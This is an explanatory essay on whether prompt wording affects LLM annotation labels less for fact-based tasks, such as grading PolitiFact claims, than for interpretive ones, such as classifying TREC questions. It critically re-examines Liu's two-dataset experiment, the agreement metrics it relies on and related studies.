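# Does Prompt Wording Matter Less When a Language Model Labels Facts Than When It Interprets Text?

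## LLM annotation, prompt wording and the two kinds of task

In LLM annotation, a large language model (LLM) follows written instructions to assign category labels to texts. An LLM is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Social scientists use LLM annotation for work that research assistants and paid crowd workers used to do, such as marking which news reports describe a protest or which speeches mention taxes. The instruction and the text together form the prompt. The same instruction can be worded in many ways, and prompt sensitivity is the degree to which the label depends on the wording. A label is stable if the item receives it under every wording. According to a 2026 hypothesis, prompt sensitivity depends on the kind of task, and labels should be more stable when they rest on facts the model has stored than when they rest on interpretation.

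In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of four animals (chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles) does not lay eggs. The model chose dogs when the word above the options was "Answers" and chickens when it was "ANSWERS". Liu (2026) found a similar effect in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, using GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort 500 questions by the type of answer each calls for. The model labelled 404 questions correctly when the instruction began "Examine the meaning of the question" and 273 when it began "If someone asks the following question". At least 131 questions therefore changed label, and the true number is probably higher because a question can also move from one wrong label to another.

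Political scientists count these labels or use them in regressions, so any effect of the wording on the labels carries over into the results. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, stress the econometric point that even labels that are 95% accurate can bias an estimate if the errors are correlated with a variable under study. Suppose one wording makes a model overlook protests in short local reports. A study that uses it will find too few protests in small towns, and a larger sample will not help. Because running another prompt is easy, researchers may also be tempted to try wordings until they get the result they hoped for, and a reader who sees only the final prompt cannot tell.

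### Codebooks and rewordings

Human coders have long assigned labels using a codebook, a written set of definitions and rules. A good codebook defines each category, gives sample texts and includes rules for ambiguous cases. In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Törnberg (2024) recommends extending it into a "prompt codebook", which also records the exact prompts and model settings so that others can reproduce the labels. Even with these rules, he expects that coding will almost always turn up difficult boundary cases that involve some subjectivity.

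A rewording changes a prompt's wording but is meant to preserve its meaning. For example, "Classify the sentiment expressed in the sentence" and "Identify the overall sentiment conveyed in the sentence", both from a list in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), ask for the same thing. Other prompts on that list also name the permitted answers, negative and positive. If adding this information changes a label, phrasing may have had little to do with it. Researchers often have a second model write the rewordings, with instructions meant to prevent such additions. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the instructions were to preserve the exact task and add nothing new.

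In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) found that swapping a concept's definition always changed more labels on average than rewording it, between 1.8 and 7 times as many across six concepts and three models. One of their examples is a report of about a dozen people who gathered outside a high school to demand that a school board member resign. One published codebook counts any demonstration of three or more people as a protest, and another requires fifty. All three models followed the definition they were given, including the report under the first and excluding it under the second. An experiment that lets definitions change while it varies the wording will therefore overstate sensitivity to wording, perhaps by a lot.

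### What the label depends on

A language model's parametric knowledge is the facts and associations that training leaves in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as opposed to information in the prompt. This knowledge can help a model identify a product's manufacturer when the product title contains only an abbreviation or a subsidiary's brand, as many do. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) reports that an LLM scored 0.833 on F1 at naming the manufacturer, while a rule that matched strings of letters scored 0.721. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, with 1 as the best.

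The answer to a knowledge-anchored task depends mainly on facts about the world. Naming the manufacturer is one example, and judging whether a politician's claim is true is another. The answer to an interpretive task depends mainly on how the annotator reads the text and the category boundaries, as when deciding whether a senator's tweet uses populist rhetoric. Liu also counts sorting questions by the type of answer they call for as interpretive, because the sorter needs to parse the question but needs to know little else. Liu calls the two kinds "hard" and "soft", which is confusing because a soft task can easily be more difficult than a hard one.

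Most real tasks fall somewhere between these ends. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, grades claims on a six-step scale. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its definitions. A "half true" claim is partially accurate but "leaves out important details or takes things out of context", while a "mostly true" claim is accurate but "needs clarification or additional information". To choose between them, an annotator must know the facts, including the ones the politician left out, and then judge whether the omission is important or merely calls for clarification. The facts alone don't settle that judgement, so fact-checking is much less knowledge-anchored in the middle of the scale than at "true" and "false". Sahitaj and colleagues found that models still had trouble telling neighbouring grades like these apart.

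Writers on annotation often use "interpretive" to mean "subjective" or "difficult". A task is subjective when careful, well-informed readers can defend different labels for the same text. It is difficult when annotators often get it wrong. Sorting questions by answer type is interpretive, but it has an answer key, and readers would agree that "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" asks for a person. Checking an obscure claim about a state budget is difficult but not subjective. Even careful work doesn't always keep these terms separate. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, label the same senators' tweets twice, once for the author's party and once for populism. They call populism the "more interpretive" construct and also list it as the harder outcome, though they claim no universal order of difficulty.

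Ambiguity might explain the differences in prompt sensitivity that the hypothesis attributes to task type. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) replicated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and served as the human coders themselves. Pairs of coders agreed on 88% of texts when the category was fiscal policy and on 53% when it was emotive rhetoric. Both tasks require comparing a text with a definition, but the second is much less clear. The researchers also ran seven open models under 64 versions of each prompt. For six of the seven, labels varied more across versions on texts that had divided the human coders. The versions added or dropped whole components, such as the definition or the classification rules, so the experiment varied more than wording. Still, it suggests a rival prediction that labels should be stable for an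 interpretive task full of clear cases but not for a fact-check of a vague claim.

Content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences, has an older, similar distinction between manifest and latent content. Manifest content is what a reader can observe directly in a text, such as who said what or what happened. Latent content is what the reader has to infer, such as an intention or an unstated cause. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) traces the manifest side to Bernard Berelson's work of 1952. The two distinctions only partly overlap. Populist rhetoric is often latent, and detecting it is interpretive. But whether a claim is true is neither manifest nor latent content, because an annotator has to get the answer from outside the text. Older writing on manifest and latent content offers little guidance on how a language model would use its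 stored facts.

### The moderator hypothesis

Liu claims that task type moderates the effect of wording, meaning that it changes the size of that effect. The same amount of rewording changes many labels on an interpretive task but few on a knowledge-anchored one, because stored facts keep the label stable. The egg question is as knowledge-anchored as a question can be, so its flip counts against the hypothesis, but doesn't refute it because the hypothesis is about averages.

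Comparing one factual task with one interpretive task cannot show whether the kind of task affects sensitivity to prompt wording. Any two datasets also differ in the number of categories, the length of the texts and the share of the most common label, and any of these differences alone could make one task more sensitive than the other. A proper test needs enough tasks of each kind to show whether the difference between the kinds is larger than the variation within them. An even better test keeps the same texts and changes only the question, as Barrie and colleagues do with party and populism.

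A fair comparison also requires rewording the prompts for both tasks in the same way. The tasks need different instructions, but both sets can undergo the same operations, such as swapping synonyms or reordering clauses. The choice of operation makes a large difference. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model to pick the better of two business plans under several phrasings with the same intended meaning. Replacing words with synonyms moved the result by about 3 percentage points, which is within noise. Turning verbs into nouns moved it by 16.5 points, and a version with restructured clauses differed from the other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. If one task gets synonyms and the other gets new sentence structures, the comparison can't show which task is more sensitive to wording.

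Models also change labels when the prompt stays the same. Mamaev and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 a second time on a small set of assassination reports with identical prompts, and 12.2% of its labels changed. Rewording the definition had changed 12.1%. Only the repeat run shows that the wording may have had no effect on this task.

The hypothesis gains support if interpretive tasks are less stable than factual ones when the prompt is reworded, across many datasets, and if the gap remains when the tasks are equally difficult and equally ambiguous. It fails if the two groups overlap heavily in stability, or if the gap disappears once stability is measured the same way for every task, which is harder to do than it looks.

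### Measuring agreement between prompts

The simplest measure is exact pairwise agreement, the share of items that receive the same label under two prompts. With more than two prompts, researchers average the agreement over all pairs. Suppose a researcher writes three versions, A, B and C, of a prompt for labeling whether a tweet is populist. The researcher applies each version to five tweets from a mixed sample and five from a sample in which populism is rare.

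| Tweet | Mixed, A | Mixed, B | Mixed, C | Rare, A | Rare, B | Rare, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | **yes** | no | no | **yes** |

In both samples, prompts A and B give all five tweets the same labels, and C matches each of them on four. The average agreement is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.87, so the two samples are equally stable by this measure. But in the mixed sample the prompts repeatedly label the same tweets populist. In the rare sample no two prompts label the same tweet populist, and agreement is high only because almost every label is "no".

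Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Its formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Observed disagreement is the share of within-tweet pairs of labels that differ. Each of the five tweets has three pairs, and two of the 15 pairs differ (A with C and B with C on tweet 5), so observed disagreement is 2/15, or 0.133, in both samples. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 15 labels differ. The mixed sample has 7 yeses and 8 noes, so its expected disagreement is 2 × 7 × 8 / (15 × 14) = 0.533 and its alpha is 1 − 0.133/0.533 = 0.75. The rare sample has 1 yes and 14 noes, so its expected disagreement is 2 × 1 × 14 / (15 × 14) = 0.133 and its alpha is exactly 0.

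The same pattern appears in real data. In one study that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, human coders judged whether texts concerned commercial issues. Pairs of coders agreed on 90% of texts, but alpha was 0.37. Of the six concepts that Mamaev and colleagues tested, hate speech had the fewest labels changed by rewording, at 1.4 to 2.2%. This is weak evidence that the models recognise hate speech consistently, because no model put more than 3.3% of the texts into the category under any definition. Two sets of labels that each marked 1% of texts at random would disagree on only about 2% of all texts.

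But alpha is unstable when one label is rare. If prompt B had also produced a "yes" for tweet 5 in the rare sample, that one label would have raised alpha from 0 to 0.46. If prompt C had produced a "no" for that tweet, every label would have been the same and alpha would have been undefined (zero divided by zero). Rare categories need large samples, and raw agreement is worth reporting alongside alpha.

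For ordered labels, Liu's pairwise agreement rate is one minus the average distance between two prompts' labels, with the longest possible distance counted as 1. If one prompt labels every claim "half true" on a six-grade truth scale and another labels every claim "mostly true", their exact agreement is 0 but their scaled agreement is 0.8, because each pair of labels is one step apart out of a possible five. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can change a result. Three rewordings of one prompt, applied to 1,000 work tasks, left 84 to 89% of the yes-or-no labels for exposure to automation unchanged. On the graded version of that label, 96 to 98% of tasks stayed within one step of the original. Using a measure that gives credit for near misses on one task and exact agreement on another will therefore create a difference in apparent stability. Alpha is a fairer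 basis for comparison because it can also account for distances but compares them with the distances expected by chance.

### Stability, accuracy and validity

None of these measures compares labels with the right answer. Accuracy is the share of labels that match an answer key, and Barrie and colleagues call stability a necessary but not sufficient condition for it. When an item has one right label, two wordings that produce different labels cannot both be right. But a model can also repeat the same wrong label under every wording, and tests of rewording cannot detect this stable error. Accuracy scores, in turn, do not measure whether prompts agree on individual items. Two prompts that are each right on 80% of items can disagree on as many as 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different items.

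Labels must also be valid, meaning that they measure the concept the researcher defined. Making labels more stable can make them less valid. Nakamura and colleagues observe that a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, is easy to repeat but usually misses the concept, while freer judgement comes closer to the concept but varies more between readers. Accurate labels are not necessarily valid either. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, shuffled a codebook so that each definition appeared under another category's name. On reports of protest events, the small open model Mistral-7B gave the label that fitted the new definitions in 11% of cases and the original label in 56%. It seems to have relied largely on the meanings it had learned in training for names such as "rally" and "march". With an unshuffled codebook, many of its labels would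 have been correct, and they might also have been very stable under rewording, because the definitions had so little influence on them.

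## The two-dataset experiment behind the claim

The evidence for the moderator hypothesis comes from a paper Liu published in April 2026. Liu had two models label two datasets, one chosen as interpretive and the other as knowledge-anchored, and compared how much rewording the prompt changed the labels in each. The models were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that anyone can download. Both date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's leading models, so the size of the effects may not carry over to newer ones.

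### Design

For the interpretive task, the models sorted 500 questions by answer type. The questions come from a competition for question-answering programs at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Li and Roth, in *Learning Question Classifiers* (2002), divided them into six classes: abbreviations, entities, descriptions, humans, locations and numeric values. The classes were meant to help a program narrow its search. A program that recognizes that "Who was the first woman killed in the Vietnam War?" asks for a person can ignore the dates and places in a document.

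For the knowledge-anchored task, Liu took 1,200 claims that PolitiFact had checked, 200 from each of its six grades. The grades run from "true" down to "pants on fire", which PolitiFact gives to claims that are false and ridiculous. The models received each claim with instructions but no evidence, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

For each dataset, Liu wrote ten short, formal "analytical" prompts and ten conversational "contextual" ones. One analytical TREC prompt asks the model to identify the kind of information a question is requesting, and a contextual one asks for the kind of answer that best fits the question's intent. Liu kept spacing and capital letters the same throughout and set the temperature to 0, which makes the model take the most probable word each time instead of choosing partly by chance. Differences between labels should then come from the prompts,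 although Liu did not report any repeat runs with identical prompts to check this.

For the TREC classes, which have no order, Liu measured exact agreement between each pair of prompts. For PolitiFact, Liu used the graded form of the pairwise agreement rate (PAR), which gives partial credit for near misses. For prompts i and j it is

PAR(i, j) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − |sᵢ(x) − sⱼ(x)| / D],

where N is the number of claims, sᵢ(x) is the score of the grade that prompt i produces for claim x, and D is the largest possible distance between two grades. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, and Liu summarised the 190 agreement rates by their mean and their standard deviation (SD):

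mean = (1/190) × Σ PAR(i, j)

SD = √[ Σ (PAR(i, j) − mean)² / 189 ].

The mean measures how often the prompts agree, and the SD measures how much that agreement varies across pairs of prompts. Liu bases the conclusion about task types mainly on the SD.

### Results and Liu's reading of them

Liu also scored each prompt against the answer key, using accuracy for TREC and "closeness" for PolitiFact. Closeness is one minus the scaled distance between the model's grade and PolitiFact's.

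| | TREC accuracy, GPT-4o mini | TREC accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | PolitiFact closeness, GPT-4o mini | PolitiFact closeness, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 prompts | 0.718 | 0.578 | 0.763 | 0.709 |
| Worst prompt | 0.546 | 0.392 | 0.755 | 0.692 |
| Best prompt | 0.808 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.721 |
| SD across prompts | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

(Liu's introduction gives the range of TREC accuracy as 0.61 to 0.90, which does not match these results.)

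The choice of prompt made a large difference on TREC. Llama labelled 378 of the 500 questions correctly with its best prompt and 196 with its worst, so at least 182 labels changed. Prompt style explains little of this difference. With GPT-4o mini, the analytical prompts averaged 0.737 and the contextual ones 0.699, but the analytical prompts alone ranged from 0.628 to 0.808. Agreement between pairs of prompts varied by more than 40 percentage points, with a standard deviation above 0.1.

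On PolitiFact, the prompt seemed to make almost no difference. Closeness barely changed, and graded agreement had an SD of about 0.02. Because partial credit might have been responsible, Liu repeated the analysis with exact matches. Accuracy fell to about 30%, and exact agreement between prompts ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, with an SD of 0.051 for one model and 0.063 for the other. These SDs are still only about half the SD on TREC.

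Liu calls this a "knowledge anchoring effect", in which the label depends largely on facts the model has stored, so phrasing has little influence. Because the models were usually wrong about PolitiFact's grades, Liu describes their behaviour on this task as "stubborn consistency", meaning that they give the same wrong answer whether the prompt is formal or conversational. Taking a majority vote over several prompts made the TREC labels much more stable, but voting cannot correct an error that every prompt produces.

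### Even agreement and high agreement

A low SD means that all pairs of prompts agree about equally often, even if they all agree rarely. Suppose three prompts grade four claims. They all give the same grade to the first two claims, and they give three different grades to each of the other two. Every pair agrees on exactly half the claims, so the mean is 0.5 and the SD is zero. In the earlier example of five tweets, the three prompts disagree about only one tweet and their agreement averages 0.87, but their SD is 0.12, which is higher than any Liu found on PolitiFact. Judged by the SD, the prompts that disagree on half their claims are perfectly reliable, and more reliable than the prompts that disagree about a single tweet.

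On exact agreement, the only measure Liu applied to both tasks in the same way, GPT-4o mini was less stable when it graded facts than when it sorted questions, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Its mean agreement on TREC, the question-sorting task, was about 0.71. On PolitiFact, the fact-grading task, 0.71 was the highest agreement between any two prompts, so most pairs must have agreed less. Liu plots Llama's agreement on TREC but does not state its mean, so this comparison covers only GPT-4o mini.

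The large SD on TREC may also come from two unusual prompts rather than the type of task. Liu singles out two prompts, one in each style, as centres of disagreement, and two such prompts out of 20 are enough to produce an SD of this size. If 18 prompts agreed with one another on 76% of questions, and each of the other two agreed with every other prompt on only 50%, mean agreement would be 0.71 and the SD would be 0.10, close to what Liu found for GPT-4o mini. Liu thinks the disagreement is spread broadly across the prompts. That may be right, but checking it would require recalculating agreement without the two unusual prompts, because the SD alone doesn't show how the disagreement is distributed.

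If two or three prompts caused most of the instability, researchers would need to guard against the occasional bad prompt, perhaps one that the model interprets as a different question. GPT-4o mini's worst prompt on TREC, which begins "If someone asks the following question", does shift attention from the question to the person asking it. If instead every rewording changed many labels, the problem would be more serious and harder to detect by inspecting the prompts.

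The description "stubborn consistency" is partly right. Two prompts that are each correct on about 30% of claims can both be correct on at most 30%. If they agree on 46% of claims, they must therefore give the same wrong grade on at least 16%, and if they agree on 71%, on at least 41%. Stable errors were common, at least between pairs of prompts. But the same agreement rates mean that switching prompts changed the grade of 29% to 54% of claims.

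Closeness hides these changes because, like accuracy, it is an average over all the claims. With GPT-4o mini, it stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 under all 20 prompts, even though no two prompts agreed on more than 71% of the individual grades. This narrow range is good evidence that no prompt was much better than the rest, but it doesn't show that the labels stayed the same.

### How graded scoring flatters agreement

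Partial credit raises agreement and shrinks the differences between prompts. Liu gives no chance baseline for the graded score, but we can calculate one if we assume the six grades are equally spaced. If they are numbered 0 to 5, the largest possible distance is 5. Two people who each pick a grade at random produce 36 equally likely combinations, whose distances add up to 70. The average distance is 70/36, or 1.94 grades, so graded agreement by chance is 1 − 1.94/5 = 0.61.

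| How two prompts assign grades | Exact agreement | Graded agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always one grade apart | 0 | 0.80 |
| Independent guesses, spread evenly over all six grades | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Independent guesses, spread evenly over three neighbouring grades | 0.33 | 0.82 |

These numbers are hypothetical and do not describe Liu's models, but they show that a high graded score can mean little. Two prompts that guess blindly among "mostly false", "half true" and "mostly true" score slightly higher than two prompts whose labels are always one grade apart.

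The same arithmetic also lowers the SD. When two prompts disagree about a claim, exact scoring takes off a full point, while graded scoring takes off only the scaled distance between the grades. If the disagreements average one and a half grades, graded scoring shrinks every difference in agreement to 30% of its size. The SDs of 0.051 and 0.063 that Liu found with exact scoring would become 0.015 and 0.019, close to Liu's graded SD of about 0.02. The change of scoring could therefore explain the whole drop from roughly 0.06 to 0.02, and only the exact-scoring figures are comparable with TREC.

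Closeness also needs a baseline. A model that answered "half true" to every claim would be off by two grades on the "true" claims, one on "mostly true", none on "half true", and one, two and three on the remaining grades. With 200 claims in each grade, its average error would be 1.5 grades and its closeness 0.70, and rewording the prompt would never change its answers. Llama's average closeness was 0.709, and its worst prompt scored 0.692, slightly below the constant answer. GPT-4o mini did better at 0.763, an average error of about 1.2 grades. Both models' exact accuracy was about 30%, well above the 17% that a constant answer would achieve, so they knew something about the claims, or could at least guess from how the claims were phrased. But these results are weak evidence that knowledge keeps the labels stable.

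After correcting for chance, agreement on PolitiFact could be higher or lower than on TREC. If the models used the TREC labels about as often as the answer key does, chance agreement would be 0.21, and GPT-4o mini's agreement of 0.71 would become (0.71 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.63. Two PolitiFact prompts that agree exactly on 60% of claims and differ by one grade on the rest would have a graded agreement of 0.92. Their corrected score would be 0.79, above TREC's, if their labels were spread evenly over all six grades, but 0.55, below TREC's, if the labels were spread evenly over only three neighbouring grades. Liu does not report how often the models used each grade. Calculating Krippendorff's alpha for both tasks would show which has the higher agreement after correcting for chance.

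Equal spacing between the grades is doubtful. Sahitaj and colleagues merged "pants on fire" into "false" because the lowest grade also reflects how ridiculous a claim is, which is separate from how true it is. On an equally spaced six-step scale, a model that switches between these two grades loses as much credit as one that switches from "true" to "mostly true", although "false" and "pants on fire" both mean the claim is false.

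Liu's prompts also offered a seventh label, "no verdict", for claims that the model could not assess. This label does not fit on a scale of truth, and Liu does not explain how it was scored. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a test of 15 models on PolitiFact's grades, included a similar label so that models could abstain when they were unsure. A model with no stored facts about the claims could still produce stable labels by choosing "no verdict" every time, however the prompt was worded.

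### Other differences between the two tasks

TREC and PolitiFact differ in more than their reliance on stored facts, most obviously in their prompts. Liu's standard TREC prompt is a single sentence of 16 words, nearly half of which list the categories, and it defines none of them. The standard PolitiFact prompt runs to more than 100 words and defines every grade. When Liu rephrased the TREC request, almost all of the model's instructions changed. In the PolitiFact prompts, the opening request is a small part of the text, and the definitions that follow may have most of the influence on the labels. Such definitions could keep labels stable whether or not the model had stored any relevant facts.

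But Liu also reworded the PolitiFact definitions, and some of the rewordings changed their meaning. In the standard prompt, "pants on fire" means a claim that is both inaccurate and ridiculous. The analytical example defines it as "completely false and highly misleading", which could describe a sober, plausible lie. The contextual example drops the part of "half true" about taking things out of context. Mamaev and colleagues found that changing definitions moves more labels than changing wording, so these edits may have lowered agreement on PolitiFact. Prompts that kept the original meanings might have produced more stable PolitiFact labels, which would help Liu's case. The longer prompts and the altered definitions bias the comparison in opposite directions, and their effects can't be separated in this experiment.

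PolitiFact's grades are also an imperfect example of factual labels, because editors have to deliberate even with the facts in front of them. According to PolitiFact, a writer researches the claim and recommends a ruling, and then a panel of at least three editors decides. Half of Liu's claims come from the three middle grades, where the facts alone are least able to determine the grade. If stored facts make the models' labels more consistent, the models should agree with themselves more often on claims graded "true" or "false" than on those graded "half true". Testing this would require no new data, but Liu does not report agreement by grade.

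TREC has the reverse problem as an example of interpretation, because many of its class boundaries are conventions that careful reading would not reveal. Dates count as numeric values, and 47 of the 500 questions ask for one. Colours, currencies and diseases all count as entities. Liu's prompts gave the models only the six category names, with "Number" in place of "numeric value". The original labelling does resemble interpretive coding in that annotators had to pick one class for each question according to their own understanding. Li and Roth acknowledge that there is "no completely clear boundary between classes". For example, "What is bipolar disorder?" might call for a definition, which belongs under description, or for a disease, which belongs under entity.

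An older program's results suggest how much those conventions matter. In 2002, Li and Roth's classifier, trained on 5,500 labelled questions, put 91% of the same 500 questions into the right class. GPT-4o mini, which is far better at processing English, reached 81% with its best prompt. The older program had learned from thousands of examples how the annotators drew the boundaries between classes, which GPT-4o mini had to guess.

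Liu argues that if rewording has such an effect on a task as constrained as TREC, the effect should be larger on interviews and other open-ended material. It may be, since interviews are longer and leave more room for different readings. But researchers who code interviews normally write a codebook first, and the lack of one may explain much of the instability in the TREC labels.

### TREC in an earlier experiment

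An earlier study, *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024), measured how much rewording changed labels on TREC and four other datasets, which allows a partial check on whether TREC is typical. It used 30 wordings of each task description, also at temperature 0. The models tested included Llama 3 70B, a larger Llama model than Liu's, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral.

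Their measure, which they call sensitivity, is based on entropy, a measure of how widely the labels for one text are spread:

S(x) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C.

Here p(y) is the share of wordings under which text x receives label y, and C is the number of possible labels. Sensitivity is 0 if all 30 wordings produce the same label and 1 if they produce every possible label equally often. On a task with six labels, a text that receives two of them equally often and no others scores 0.39. Errica and colleagues averaged this score over all the texts in a dataset, first with prompts that only named the categories and then with prompts that also described them.

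| Dataset and task | Llama 3 70B, names only | Llama 3 70B, with descriptions | Mixtral, names only | Mixtral, with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC: type of answer | 0.127 | 0.141 | 0.223 | 0.182 |
| RTE: whether one statement follows from another | 0.157 | 0.213 | 0.195 | 0.176 |
| CommitmentBank: whether a statement follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.203 | 0.013 |
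| Web of Science: academic field of a text | 0.043 | 0.034 | 0.112 | 0.124 |
| DBPedia: type of thing a text describes | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.053 | 0.054 |

Each of these tasks depends mainly on reading the text, and none is a fact-check, so the study cannot show how interpretive tasks compare with knowledge-anchored ones. It does show how much tasks of one kind can differ. With Llama 3 and category names alone, TREC was seven times as sensitive as DBPedia. If Liu had chosen DBPedia as the interpretive task, the labels might have looked very stable. Sensitivity also varied by model, with CommitmentBank among the steadiest datasets for Llama 3 and among the least steady for Mixtral.

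Some of the differences come from the measure, which divides by ln C. An even split between two labels therefore scores 1 on RTE, which has two labels, and 0.26 on DBPedia, which has 14, so RTE's scores are high partly because it has few labels. The same adjustment explains only a small part of the sevenfold gap between TREC and DBPedia, because an even two-way split scores about one and a half times as high on TREC. Errica and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the measure rather than a benchmark, but the results are enough to show that one dataset cannot represent all interpretive tasks.

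The results in the table also only partly support the suggestion that TREC labels were unstable because the prompts lacked definitions. Describing the categories made Mixtral less sensitive on TREC but made Llama 3 slightly more so. On DBPedia, descriptions tripled Llama 3's sensitivity, so longer instructions are evidently not enough by themselves to make labels stable.

Targeted rules worked much better. When Errica and colleagues ranked the TREC questions by Llama 3's sensitivity, the ten most sensitive all asked for dates, such as "When did Hawaii become a state?" They added a one-sentence rule to the prompt that questions about dates belong in the class Number. Average sensitivity on those ten questions fell from 0.61 to 0.21, and the number of correct labels rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. A similar rule about colours had an even stronger effect. Llama 3 labelled "What color is indigo?"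 wrongly under all 30 wordings without the rule and correctly under all 30 with it.

The added sentences nearly state the answers, as any good codebook rule does. The date questions themselves are easy to understand. Llama 3's labels varied because the prompt didn't specify which category dates belong to, so the model's choice could change with each wording. At least some of the instability on TREC therefore comes from incomplete instructions, which researchers can fix, rather than from the task being interpretive.

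Ambiguity probably explains some of the rest. Description, Entity and Number were the most sensitive classes for Llama 3, and Errica and colleagues had themselves found many of the Description and Entity questions hard to classify. Similarly, Nakamura and colleagues found that labels for political science texts usually varied more across prompts when human coders had disagreed about the text. Liu's experiment did not measure human disagreement, so it cannot show whether PolitiFact claims and TREC questions differ in the knowledge they require or only in how clear-cut they are.

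### What the experiment establishes

Liu's firmest result concerns TREC alone. Rephrasing the prompt moved GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 26 percentage points and Llama's by 36, with the model, categories, questions and formatting all held fixed. Liu wrote all the prompts, and notes that a group of researchers with different habits of phrasing would probably have produced more variation. A result from a single prompt of this kind that doesn't define the categories therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording.

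The comparison between the tasks establishes a narrower claim than the moderator hypothesis, which is that Liu's PolitiFact prompts were more interchangeable than the TREC prompts. None stood out as much better or worse, and agreement rates varied less from pair to pair. Picking one at random would have made little difference to how close the labels were, on average, to PolitiFact's grades. But two researchers who picked different prompts would have got different grades for roughly a third to a half of the claims. For GPT-4o mini, this disagreement rate was no lower than the average on TREC.

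## Controlled comparisons of factual and opinion questions

Liu compared one dataset of each kind, using different prompts and different scores for the two. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared three datasets of each kind and applied the same changes and the same score to all six. It also differed from Liu's study by comparing exam questions that have a correct answer with survey questions about the model's own opinions and values. Answers to the opinion questions were less stable, but most of the difference came from changes to how the prompt presented the question and its options, and little came from wording.

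### Six datasets and seven kinds of change

The factual questions came from MMLU (exam questions on academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and CulturalBench-Easy (knowledge of different cultures). The opinion questions came from the Political Compass Test (which places people on an economic and a social axis), ValueBench (a collection of questionnaires about values) and the World Values Survey (an international survey of attitudes). Kamal and colleagues put these questions to models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They name only the families, so readers can't tell how large or recent the models were, or repeat the experiment exactly.

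Every prompt included an instruction to choose one labelled option, and the temperature was 0. Four of the seven kinds of change affected the wording: paraphrasing the instruction, swapping words for near-synonyms, adding small spelling mistakes, and restating the instruction in a logically equivalent form. The other three affected presentation: changing the layout (spacing, capitals, separators), replacing the labels A, B, C and D with numbers or symbols, and reordering the options.

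The score is a consistency ratio, which Kamal and colleagues calculated for each question, model and kind of change:

C = (variants that produce the most common answer) / (all variants).

If eight of ten paraphrases produce "agree" and two produce "disagree", the consistency ratio is 0.8. Pairwise agreement on the same ten answers is 0.64, because 29 of the 45 pairs match. Consistency ratios therefore look higher than the agreement rates Liu reported, and the two aren't directly comparable.

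| Kind of change | Consistency, factual | Consistency, opinion | Gap | Opinion instability ÷ factual instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 | 1.3 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 | 2.0 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 | 1.3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 | 1.8 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 | 1.3 |
| Logical equivalent | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 | 1.3 |
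| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 | 1.1 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.062 | 1.4 |

The last column shows instability, which is one minus consistency. Option order and layout together account for two thirds of the overall gap. Consistency averaged over the four wording changes alone is 0.939 for factual questions and 0.917 for opinion questions, a gap of about 0.023.

Factual and opinion questions differ little in their sensitivity to wording in absolute terms. Paraphrasing produces the largest gap of any wording change, yet it changes only about five more answers in every hundred on opinion questions than on factual ones. The relative difference looks large, since instability under paraphrase nearly doubles, from 0.062 on factual questions to 0.112 on opinion questions. Liu's hypothesis doesn't specify which scale matters. The absolute gap is more useful for estimating how many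 labels will change, while the ratio is more relevant to whether models process the two types differently.

Swapping in synonyms produced almost no gap between factual and opinion questions on either scale. On factual questions, all four wording changes produced nearly the same consistency, around 0.94, which may be because a small set of questions is unstable under any change. On opinion questions, full paraphrases reduced consistency more than synonyms did. These results fit the hypothesis only for the larger changes of wording.

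### The option-order scores

The very low scores for option order may partly reflect how Kamal and colleagues scored the answers. When they replaced the labels, they converted each answer back to the original option before comparing. They don't clearly state that they did the same when they reordered the options. If they compared only letters, a model that always chose "agree" would seem to change its answer whenever "agree" moved from A to D.

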